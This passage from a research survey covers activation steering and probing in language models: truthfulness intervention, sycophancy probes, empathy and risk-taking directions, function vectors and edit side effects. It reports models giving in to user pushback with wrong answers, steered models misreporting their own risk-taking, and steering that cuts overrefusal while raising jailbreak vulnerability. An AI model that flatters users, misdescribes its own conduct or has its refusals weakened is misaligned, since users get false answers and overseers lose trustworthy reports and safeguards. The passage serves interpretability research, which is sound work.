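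A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. Turning it down to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as its label would suggest. But the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text remained as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other clean switch of this kind. However, the text had usually broken down at the strengths where a switch might appear, so this doesn't show that such switches are rare.

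The effect of editing several features together is also hard to predict from their labels. Three features in Qwen have labels unrelated to recipes or car repair: philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Turning down any one of them at a strength of −500 left recipes and car repair instructions intact. When all three were turned down together, 7 of 72 answers had the layout of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of some of the content. The same damage appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions that disturbed the activations about as much. Five other sets of three features caused different kinds of damage but never this one.

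## Probes for truthfulness, sycophancy, empathy and risk-taking

A probe for a trait such as truthfulness is built from labelled examples, so it avoids the problem of wrong SAE labels. But it can still be far better at detecting the trait than at controlling it, and researchers have measured this gap for several traits.

### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention, the method that Li and colleagues used to make LLaMA-7B more truthful, was an early success. They developed it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It has four steps:

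1. Run the model on 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer, and save every attention head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48 of the model's 1,024.
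4. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to each selected head's output. Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the steering strength.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get full marks by always replying "I have no comment". On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. With the same directions and settings, it also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. But putting example questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a higher main score than the intervention did, 49.5% against 43.5%.

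The method has worked less well on newer models. In tests reported in *REAL* (2025), it raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA from 25.5% to 27.4% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 39.5% to 30.7%. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reported modest gains on a chat version of Llama 2.

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found no gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best setting scored 56%, and ordinary decoding scored 58%. This was a weak test because the difference was two answers in 100 and Sun's strongest push, α = 5, was a third of the strength Li and colleagues chose. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its score by 12 points on 200 questions.

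Newer models may have fewer misconceptions to correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61.1% on all 817 questions without intervention. Sun cautions that only matched experiments could confirm this explanation.

The original recipe's fixed shift was also far from the best possible edit, since one that Wang and Veitch trained for the probe-selected heads did much better.

### Why an accurate probe can fail to steer

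Li and colleagues compared two choices for the steering direction θ, the probe's own weights and the difference in means between true and false answers. At their best strengths, the probe's weights raised the score from 30.5% to 34.8%, and the difference in means raised it to 42.3%. A small example shows how the direction that best detects true answers can be less effective for steering the model.

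Suppose an activation has just two coordinates:

x₁ = c + n

x₂ = n

Here c is +1 if the text has some concept and −1 if it doesn't, and n is unrelated noise that averages zero, such as how formal the text is. The probe w = (1, −1) computes

w·x = x₁ − x₂ = c

so it is right every time. The second coordinate tells us nothing about the concept by itself, but the probe uses it to cancel the noise in the first.

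Now suppose the model's behaviour depends on x₁ + x₂. Adding αw gives

(x₁ + α) + (x₂ − α) = x₁ + x₂

so the behaviour stays the same at every strength, although the probe's score rises by 2α. The average activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so the difference in means is (2, 0). Adding α times this vector raises x₁ + x₂ by 2α, and the behaviour changes.

However, the difference in means is the worse detector. It computes c + n (up to a factor of 2), and if n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of c + n matches c only 69% of the time. So the difference in means gives control here despite its mediocre accuracy, while the perfect probe gives none.

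The probe's direction can sometimes be the better choice. If the behaviour depended on x₁ − x₂ instead, a push of the same length would have more effect along the probe's direction than along the difference in means. Which direction steers better depends on how later layers use the activation, and a probe's training data contain no information about that. In practice the difference in means often steers better, as it did on AxBench, even though the two directions detected concepts about equally well there.

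Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this mismatch the predict/control discrepancy. Both had worked on inference-time intervention. They accept that probes can pick up irrelevant correlations, but they also suggest a cause that comes from how transformers work. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

t′ = t + A t_prev

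If v is the direction for toxic language, the resulting vector can contain two toxicity directions, v for the current word and Av for the previous one. A probe trained on text whose final word is harmless may learn only Av. Subtracting Av would then remove the previous word's toxicity but leave the current word's, which might matter more for what the model writes next. The best edit would probably subtract some of each, in proportions we could find only by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible mechanism that nobody has yet shown in a real model.

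Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured what the two-coordinate example illustrates. They studied 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and measured a concept by the total probability of next tokens that express it. For a small push v, the change in that probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the next-token scores, and r marks the tokens that express the concept. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors are:

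- **Capacity**, σ(Jv): how much the push changes the output at all. In the example, pushing along w has no capacity.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r): how much room the context leaves for the concept. This is small when the concept's tokens have almost no probability or already have nearly all of it.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv): whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

Low capacity cut the effect of a push by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make a push suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The output was sensitive to few directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 out of several thousand, and these changed with the context. Difference-in-means directions had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to high-capacity directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending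 on the model, and detection got only 3% worse. This is good evidence that ordinary probes often steer badly because they rely on parts of the activation that have little effect on later layers. The measure suits topics better than traits such as honesty, which have no obvious list of associated words.

### Giving in to pushback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user rather than tell the truth. In one common form, the model answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user expresses doubt.

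In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect this switch in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using TruthfulQA questions. The best probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate. They then steered along the probes' directions in different parts of each model and measured the model's accuracy after the user's challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
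|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction, selected attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Prompt telling the model to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |

The residual-stream probe was nearly perfect, but steering with it gave much less control than steering with probes on a few attention heads. Steering those heads cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Genadi and colleagues searched for the best steering strength and number of heads. On Llama, a simple prompt did nearly as well as steering.

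Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared good and bad probes for the same behaviour. They published their hypotheses before collecting data. They then asked eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights 568 trivia questions and challenged the answers with plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, distress, or an appeal to other people's opinions.

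A probe could do well here just by detecting hard questions. To prevent this, Aamir and Bin Adil used questions on which the model gave in to one kind of pushback but resisted another. They built each direction by averaging the difference between the model's activations in the two cases, measured at the last token before its reply. They then scored the direction on held-out questions. As on AxBench, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They had decided in advance that a direction needed at least 0.70 to be usable.

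No model below 7 billion weights reached that score, and all three larger ones did. The researchers then removed the direction v, scaled to length 1, from three models' residual streams at every layer:

h ← h − (v·h)v

This operation, called ablation, removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The table gives its effect on flips, exchanges where the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

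| Model | Probe score | Test questions | Flips before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the best direction had a clear effect, cutting flips by about a quarter. The share of exchanges in which the model committed to no answer fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model didn't start avoiding the question.

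Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's score predicts whether its direction affects behaviour. The results fit that conclusion, but three models are too few to establish it. The experiment detected no effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the interval includes a cut of 4.8 points, so it doesn't rule one out. The Llama interval does rule out a cut that large. However, the software used to install hooks made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of exchanges, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1% in the researchers' usual software. They predicted no effect in a fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, which had a score of 0.720, but put off that test because of its cost.

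The direction may also partly detect the wording of the pushback. For each question, the two exchanges being compared always used different kinds of pushback, so wording and outcome varied together. Aamir and Bin Adil checked for this by building a separate direction within each kind of pushback. All of these directions were broadly similar, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole signal. Grading adds more uncertainty, as the judge model agreed with one author on 81% of 200 sampled exchanges. Aamir and Bin Adil used full numerical precision throughout because running a model at lower precision changed about one verdict in ten.

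### Empathy

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defined empathy as a willingness to set aside an assigned goal to help someone in need. In one scenario, a model assigned to collect coins sees someone being harassed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses to such scenarios. In each pair, one response put the person first and the other put the task first. Cadile computed a difference in means from 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15.

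| Model | Detection score | Steering success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1.000 | 61.7% | Almost always coherent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 65.3% | Coherent at every strength tried |
| Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 94.4%, counting only pushes towards empathy | Collapsed when pushed away from empathy |

The detection result is less impressive than it looks because, with only 15 test pairs, 5% of random directions scored at least 0.857. Cadile also reports the best score from five layers on those same pairs. The steering figures are rough too, because the paper's results for individual scenarios average about three points higher than these figures for each model.

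Dolphin is a version of Llama 3.1 trained to remove its safety guardrails. When steered away from empathy, it gave empty answers, fragments of code, or the word "move" over and over. No one could have predicted from its detection score of 0.996 that steering toward empathy would work but steering away from it would destroy the output. Cadile suggests that safety training might make models more robust to steering, but Phi-3 and Qwen differ from Dolphin in many other ways.

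In a scenario about suicide, steering succeeded only 50% of the time on Phi-3 and Qwen. Cadile interprets this as resistance in a situation where safety matters. Another explanation is that all three models already responded with a lot of empathy here, so steering towards empathy could add little.

### Wagers after a loss

People tend to take more risk while a loss exists only on paper and less once they have settled it. Economists call this the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, investigated whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and settled outcomes, and whether that representation affects how much it bets.

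They computed a direction at layer 18 as the difference in mean activations between the two sides of 756 matched pairs of prompts. The direction separated paper outcomes from settled ones on new prompts, including some written by another AI model. They then added it at several strengths while Gemma answered 648 prompts about casinos and investments, with wagers from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.

| Steering strength | −50 | +50 | +75 | +100 | +150 |
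|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in wager (francs) | +11.8 | +7.2 | +8.2 | +15.2 | +12.8 |
| Median change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the direction controlled betting, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Here both raised the average slightly, and the typical wager didn't change.

Malformed replies complicate this result. Gemma had to reply with exactly two whole numbers, a wager and a risk rating, but at a strength of −50 it failed to do so on 222 of the 648 prompts. A program reading such a reply can mistake another number for the wager. When Walsh and Barkett analysed only the correctly formatted replies, they again found small average changes and a median of zero.

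It is harder to tell whether steering changed Gemma's representation of the outcome in a way that later layers could use. The researchers asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper. It chose "settled" 14.0% of the time without steering and 19.8% at +100, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. This check used a slightly different direction, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Still, if steering hardly changes Gemma's answers to a direct question about the concept, the lack of effect on its wagers is only weak evidence that it doesn't use the concept when it bets.

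The study also shows how a correlation can mislead someone choosing a direction to edit. Across prompts, wagers were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the probe's reading. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for other features of the prompts, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

### What a model says and what it does

A risk-taking direction might also change how a model describes itself without changing how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured behaviour with two games that psychologists use with people, in which the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and can lose it by going too far. They measured self-report with a personality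 questionnaire and a questionnaire about willingness to take specific risks.

The researchers built directions in nine ways and added each one at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. They measured the probabilities of possible answers rather than generated text, so badly formatted answers could not distort the results.

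| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
| The model's own risky and cautious choices | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |

Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taker made the models describe themselves as risk-takers, but never clearly changed how they played. Directions built from a model's own choices changed how it played without clearly changing how it described itself. Only 7% of their effect carried over to the other game, so even these were not general risk-taking directions.

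Instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from shortcuts. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also tells the model to choose large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such shortcuts from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report, so the researchers could add one and subtract the other. This moved behaviour and self-report in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, so asking it about itself is a poor way to check the edit. The experiments covered single decisions, so longer tasks might give a different result.

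### Sufficient and necessary directions

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour that would otherwise be absent, which would make it sufficient for that behaviour. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour stops where it would otherwise occur, which would make the direction necessary. Either result applies only to the inputs, layers and strengths that the researchers tested.

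A direction can be sufficient to control a behaviour without being necessary for it. If the earlier example had a third coordinate, x₃, that was always 0 in ordinary use, and the behaviour depended on x₁ + x₂ + x₃, then adding to x₃ would control the behaviour, but ablating x₃ would do nothing because it is already 0. Joshi and colleagues therefore call a direction that steers successfully a control handle. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that steering can work even where a logit lens readout finds nothing.

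*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a direction that predicts when a model will fail at medical tasks. Erasing that direction lowered performance by 3.6 points, so the model apparently relied on something there, but steering along it did not correct the failures. Adding the same vector in every case may not work when the right change differs from case to case.

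Aamir and Bin Adil tested only removing the direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rate was still 13.0% after ablation, so the direction was not necessary for most flips. They suggest adding the direction as a next step, which should make the model give in more often if adding has the opposite effect of removing.

Ablation sets the component along v to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. Cadile's empathy readings for Phi-3 ran from about −24 for the least empathetic texts to −10 for the most, so ablating that direction would give a reading of zero, more empathetic than any of the texts. Replacing the component with its average value would avoid this.

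Ablation can also damage something the model needs to answer at all. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve shortcut directions from the models' activations, steering had almost no effect on the questionnaire answers, while removing twelve random directions made no difference. But removing the shortcuts also shifted the models' unsteered answers, so it may have disrupted how they answer questionnaires in general.

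If an edit has no effect, researchers need to check that the method could have produced one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a steering experiment with such a check planned in advance. Steering the model at the point where it gives its answer should have changed that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so the authors drew no conclusion from their steering results.

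The behaviour's starting rate also matters when interpreting a steering result. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that identified the truth perfectly, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on how often the model told a rival the truth. The model never told the rival the truth before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

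## Steering vectors whose effects are hard to forecast

A steering vector can represent a task instead of a trait. A researcher gives a model worked examples of a task, such as naming the opposite of a word, and averages the resulting activations into a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations as it processes a prompt without examples can make it do the task. Function vectors often work, but the usual ways of reading activations are little help in predicting when they will.

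### Making a function vector

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, old:", a model will usually write "young". Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe the original recipe for turning such examples into a vector:

1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain ten examples of the task, and average each attention head's output.
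2. Run it on prompts whose examples are paired at random, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how far this brings back the right answer.
3. Add up the averages for the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector v.
4. On a new prompt with no examples, replace h with h + λv at one layer, where λ is the steering strength.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* computes its steering vectors more simply. It takes the average residual stream at the last token of prompts with 15 correct examples and subtracts the average for prompts with 15 incorrect ones. It covers 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task has eight phrasings, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". A vector from one phrasing can be tried on the other seven, which gives 8 × 7 × 12 × 6 = 4,032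 pairs across all tasks and models.

The vectors mostly still worked when the phrasing changed. On base Llama, the vector for plurals was 84.5% accurate on the original phrasing and 88.7% on others. The largest drop was for translating English into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. These figures are for the best layer and strength found in a search.

Before running the experiments, the study's author also recorded predictions of how accurate steering would be on each task. Few steering studies include such predictions, and these were often far off.

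| Task | Forecast | Result across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 35–55% | 82–98% |
| Capital of a country | 40–65% | 24–98% |
| Broader category of a word | 25–45% | 9–90% |
| Capitalise a word | 0–5% | 3–87% |
| Reverse a word | 0–8% | 3–39% |

Each model's accuracy on the task without examples or steering was a better predictor. It correlated with steering accuracy at 0.73 to 0.87, which suggests that function vectors bring out abilities the model already has. Some correlation is expected anyway, because accuracy after steering includes questions the model would have got right without it.

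### Where the logit lens finds nothing

The study mainly tested whether the logit lens, which turns an intermediate activation into scores for the next token, could show which vectors would work. The author applied the lens to unsteered prompts and counted a task as readable if, at some layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of examples. Steering counted as working if its accuracy was above 10%. The author expected to find tasks that the lens could read but steering could not control. Among the 72 combinations of task and model, it was more common for steering to work on a task that the lens could not read.

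| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lens could read the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens could not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

Steering worked in 95% of the cases where the lens showed the answer and in 91% of those where it didn't. Using the lens to choose edits would have barely raised the success rate and would have excluded ten edits that worked. But steering failed only four times in total, so no readout could have helped much in this test.

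Reading the vectors themselves was no more informative. Some vectors for past tenses and plurals were over 90% accurate, but the lens decoded them as fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On Llama, vectors for several tasks worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens could read answers only at layers 28 to 32. The paper concludes that a function vector is more like an instruction than an answer. The same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't contain either answer.

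The largest gaps between steering and reading are less convincing. On base Llama, steering produced the right capital up to 88.0% of the time, while the lens found it at most 5.6% of the time. The lens did best at layer 32, the model's last, where it should roughly reproduce the model's own output. Even after steering, when the model was writing the capital, the lens found it at most 7.8% of the time. A difference in scoring could explain this. A steered answer was correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens had to find it in the next token. Three of the ten cases involve naming a word's first letter. There, the letter only had to appear somewhere in three tokens, so a model might pass by repeating the word.

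In Mistral, by contrast, steering often made the answer readable through the lens. In one test, on the colours of objects, the lens's success rate rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. The paper suggests that function vectors write the answer into the residual stream in Mistral, but redirect attention or the MLP layers in Llama and Gemma. Some of this difference might come from how the models split words into tokens.

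### What another readout might have found

The study did not try a tuned lens or a sparse autoencoder. Billa (2026) compared several readouts in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, but for vectors that push towards one particular answer. For example, Billa made a vector for "Spanish" by taking the average activation on prompts whose answer is "Spanish" and subtracting the average on related prompts with other answers.

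For these vectors the logit lens was a good forecaster. Billa built 25 sets of prompts with matched formats and two possible answers each. Across the 24 sets used in the comparison, the lens's best accuracy on a set predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The reason is simple if the lens is roughly linear. With W as the matrix that turns activations into token scores, adding a vector d changes the scores to

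W(h + d) = Wh + Wd

so the lens reading of d shows which tokens will gain. This works best near the end of the model, where few layers remain to transform d. A function vector added at layer 4 passes through most of the model first.

Billa's correlation was only 0.18 across tasks with different formats and numbers of answers. The higher figure also comes partly from concepts that the lens could not read and steering could not affect. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 on two models and 0.84 to 0.93 on three others.

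More sensitive readouts detected more information but did not give better forecasts of steering effects. On Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. A tuned lens could read answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but choosing the steering layer with it gave the best result on only one of five tasks. On the other four, the layer chosen with the logit lens matched or almost matched the best layer. So a tuned lens might have read some of the ten unreadable cases without better predicting which edits would work.

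It may be more useful to read what later layers do with a vector. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that affect refusal. An attention head sets how much weight to give each token and what information to copy from it, and the vectors mostly affected the copying. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance when the researchers froze the weights every head gave to tokens. Following a vector through the copying step revealed recognisable concepts, even when the vector itself had no clear interpretation. The small loss from freezing the weights fits poorly with the suggestion that function vectors redirect attention, although refusal vectors may work differently.

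### One vector for four tasks

Most steering relies on some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah's 2024 statement of it includes two claims that matter for editing:

- **Intensity as scaling:** moving further along a direction means more of the same concept.
- **Composition as addition:** the sum of two directions represents both concepts together.

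If both claims held generally, an editor could test a vector at one strength and extrapolate to others, or test two vectors separately and combine them. Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to each claim in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He used gradient descent to train a single vector together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steers a language model for a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not for the other three. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

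A toy network shows how this is possible. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, as in many MLP layers, and let s be how far the activation has moved along v. Three such units can compute

b_k(s) = relu(s − k + 1) − 2 relu(s − k) + relu(s − k − 1)

This equals 1 when s = k and 0 at every other whole number. If b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄ each trigger a different task, strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 along one direction select those four tasks.

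Addition can fail in a similar way. Let s₁ and s₂ be the distances moved along two vectors, and suppose that

- relu(s₁ − s₂) triggers task 1
- relu(s₂ − s₁) triggers task 2
- relu(s₁ + s₂ − 1) triggers task 3

Adding the first vector alone gives s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, which triggers only task 1. Adding the second alone triggers only task 2. Adding both turns off tasks 1 and 2 and triggers task 3. We don't know whether the models in Hewitt's experiments worked like this, but ordinary non-linear layers can.

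One could object that Hewitt deliberately searched for strange vectors. Gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions, and it just as readily finds adversarial images that people rarely come across by accident. Hewitt anticipated this objection and disputes that his vectors are less natural than others. He argues that an average of activations is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better than differences in means. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

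Hewitt is right that nobody has a good definition of naturalness, and that linearity is no guarantee. But even without a definition, his vectors differ from ordinary trained ones, because they were trained to change task with strength or when added together, while an ordinary vector is trained to do one task well. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how often a researcher would get one without deliberately training for it. Hewitt says the experiments don't rule out some directions being truly linear.

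Vectors not designed as counterexamples give some idea of how common the problem is. Xu and colleagues found that effects grew linearly at small strengths, then flattened. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that an AI-disclaimer feature removed disclaimers whether they turned it up or down, and that three harmless-looking features together corrupted recipes. Ordinary vectors can therefore break both rules, though less dramatically than Hewitt's. Extrapolation seems safest for small changes in strength.

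### Forecasting from the behaviour or the vector

The type of behaviour might help predict what an edit will do if the direction alone isn't enough. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, using a difference in means from 200 examples for each. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

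| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This explanation is plausible for public figures, which did worst throughout the paper. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits in another experiment.

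As steering strength increased, the behaviour typically became stronger, peaked and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell all the way. Averaged over all the trials, relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and 82.4 or 78.6 with prompting, depending on the model. A little algebra suggests why strong pushes lose the question. Layers rescale their input to a standard size, so what mainly matters is its direction:

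(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

As α grows, this approaches v/‖v‖, which is the same for every prompt, so the next layer receives almost no information about what the user asked.

Bas and Novak also tested whether behaviours with a bigger separation between positive and negative examples were easier to steer. The correlation was −0.045, essentially zero. Their paper describes the separation both as a distance between activations and as a difference in how strongly the examples showed the trait, so it is unclear which of these failed to predict steerability.

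Agreement between training examples looks like a more promising predictor than distance. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences in the training data pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may not match any of them. Agreement can be measured without generating steered text, so it could count as a real forecast. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported that a vector's effect varies widely between inputs and sometimes reverses.

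### Forecasting from the first few tokens

Other methods start the steered run and use early signs to predict whether it will succeed. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) collected 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts and trained a classifier on how the steering effect spreads through the model's layers and early tokens. On concepts it had not seen, the classifier scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure that balances false alarms and misses across the possible outcomes, where 1 is perfect. Using the classifier to search for a good steering strength gave nearly the best possible results with a small fraction of the usual computation, though each prediction still required starting a steered run.

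Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, proposed two internal signals. The branching factor measures how many next tokens the model is effectively choosing between:

B = exp(−Σ p log p)

B is 1 when the model assigns all the probability to one next token, and 4 when it splits the probability equally among four. A sharp drop in B can mean that the model is stuck repeating itself, while a rise can mean either that it has new plausible continuations or that its output is becoming random.

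The second signal helps to tell these apart. It applies the lens to the activation before steering (p), the activation after steering (p̂) and the steering vector itself (q), and compares them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) − KL(p̂‖q)

A positive value means steering has moved the model's reading towards the vector's. This measure should work well for vectors with a readable topic, but it may work poorly for function vectors, because the lens decodes many of them as gibberish.

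Jafari and colleagues steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, such as London and anger, and had the models continue the words "I think". They then trained a regression to predict the product of two scores from a judge model, one for the concept and one for coherence. The regression explained 47% of the variation when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 54% when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.84, although Gemini's were higher.

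This accuracy is useful for a monitor, but it is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting, because the regression used signals from all 30 tokens of text generated after the edit. The regression also took steering strength as an input, which alone may explain some of the accuracy. Nine concepts and one family of models are too few to show that the indicators work elsewhere.

### The same recipe on different models

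Steering results often fail to carry over from one model to another. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and a related method, task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt containing five examples, and it replaces the model's activation instead of being added to it. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieves with five examples in its prompt.

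| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors fell short of the 90% mark in nearly half of all combinations, even though every row uses the best layer and the search covered the number of attention heads and the steering strength. The original method's assumption that a few heads hold most of the information about a task was not always true. For capitals on Mistral 7B, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the model's heads.

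Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' designs, including number of layers, number of heads and vocabulary size, but found no clear pattern. The steering method also matters. In Da Silva's tests, translation from English into another language was especially hard to steer, whereas in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steering with difference-in-means vectors produced English-to-Spanish translations with 80% to 91% accuracy.

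The best steering strength also differs between models. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used the same method to make seven models explain things with analogies. The Gemma 2 models did best at a strength of 1.0, gaining 0.53 to 0.80 on a combined quality score, and collapsed at higher strengths. Llama 3.1 gained only 0.15. Qwen 2.5 was still improving at 2.0, the highest strength tried, so a setting that works well on Qwen could ruin Gemma's output. Asking for analogies in the prompt worked better than steering.

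### Three kinds of specificity

Even an edit that reliably produces the intended behaviour can have side effects, and how many a researcher finds depends on where they look. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the model still writes fluently and does unrelated tasks as well as before.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviour that should stay the same does stay the same.
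- **Robust specificity:** that related behaviour also survives unusual or hostile inputs.

They measure each as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on a suitable test. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they list, eight had checked general specificity in some form, two had checked control specificity and none robust specificity. Newer test suites have begun to cover more. For example, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes measuring language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability alongside the intended effect.

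Goyal and Daumé used overrefusal as their case study. A model overrefuses when it turns down a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted models to answer these requests while still refusing harmful ones, and tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion weights.

Steering generally reduced overrefusal. It mostly preserved general abilities, and the models still refused most plainly harmful requests, so the edits would have passed the checks that earlier studies used. But the models became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the researchers had designed the steering to keep them refusing harmful requests.

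## Describing activations in sentences and editing the sentences

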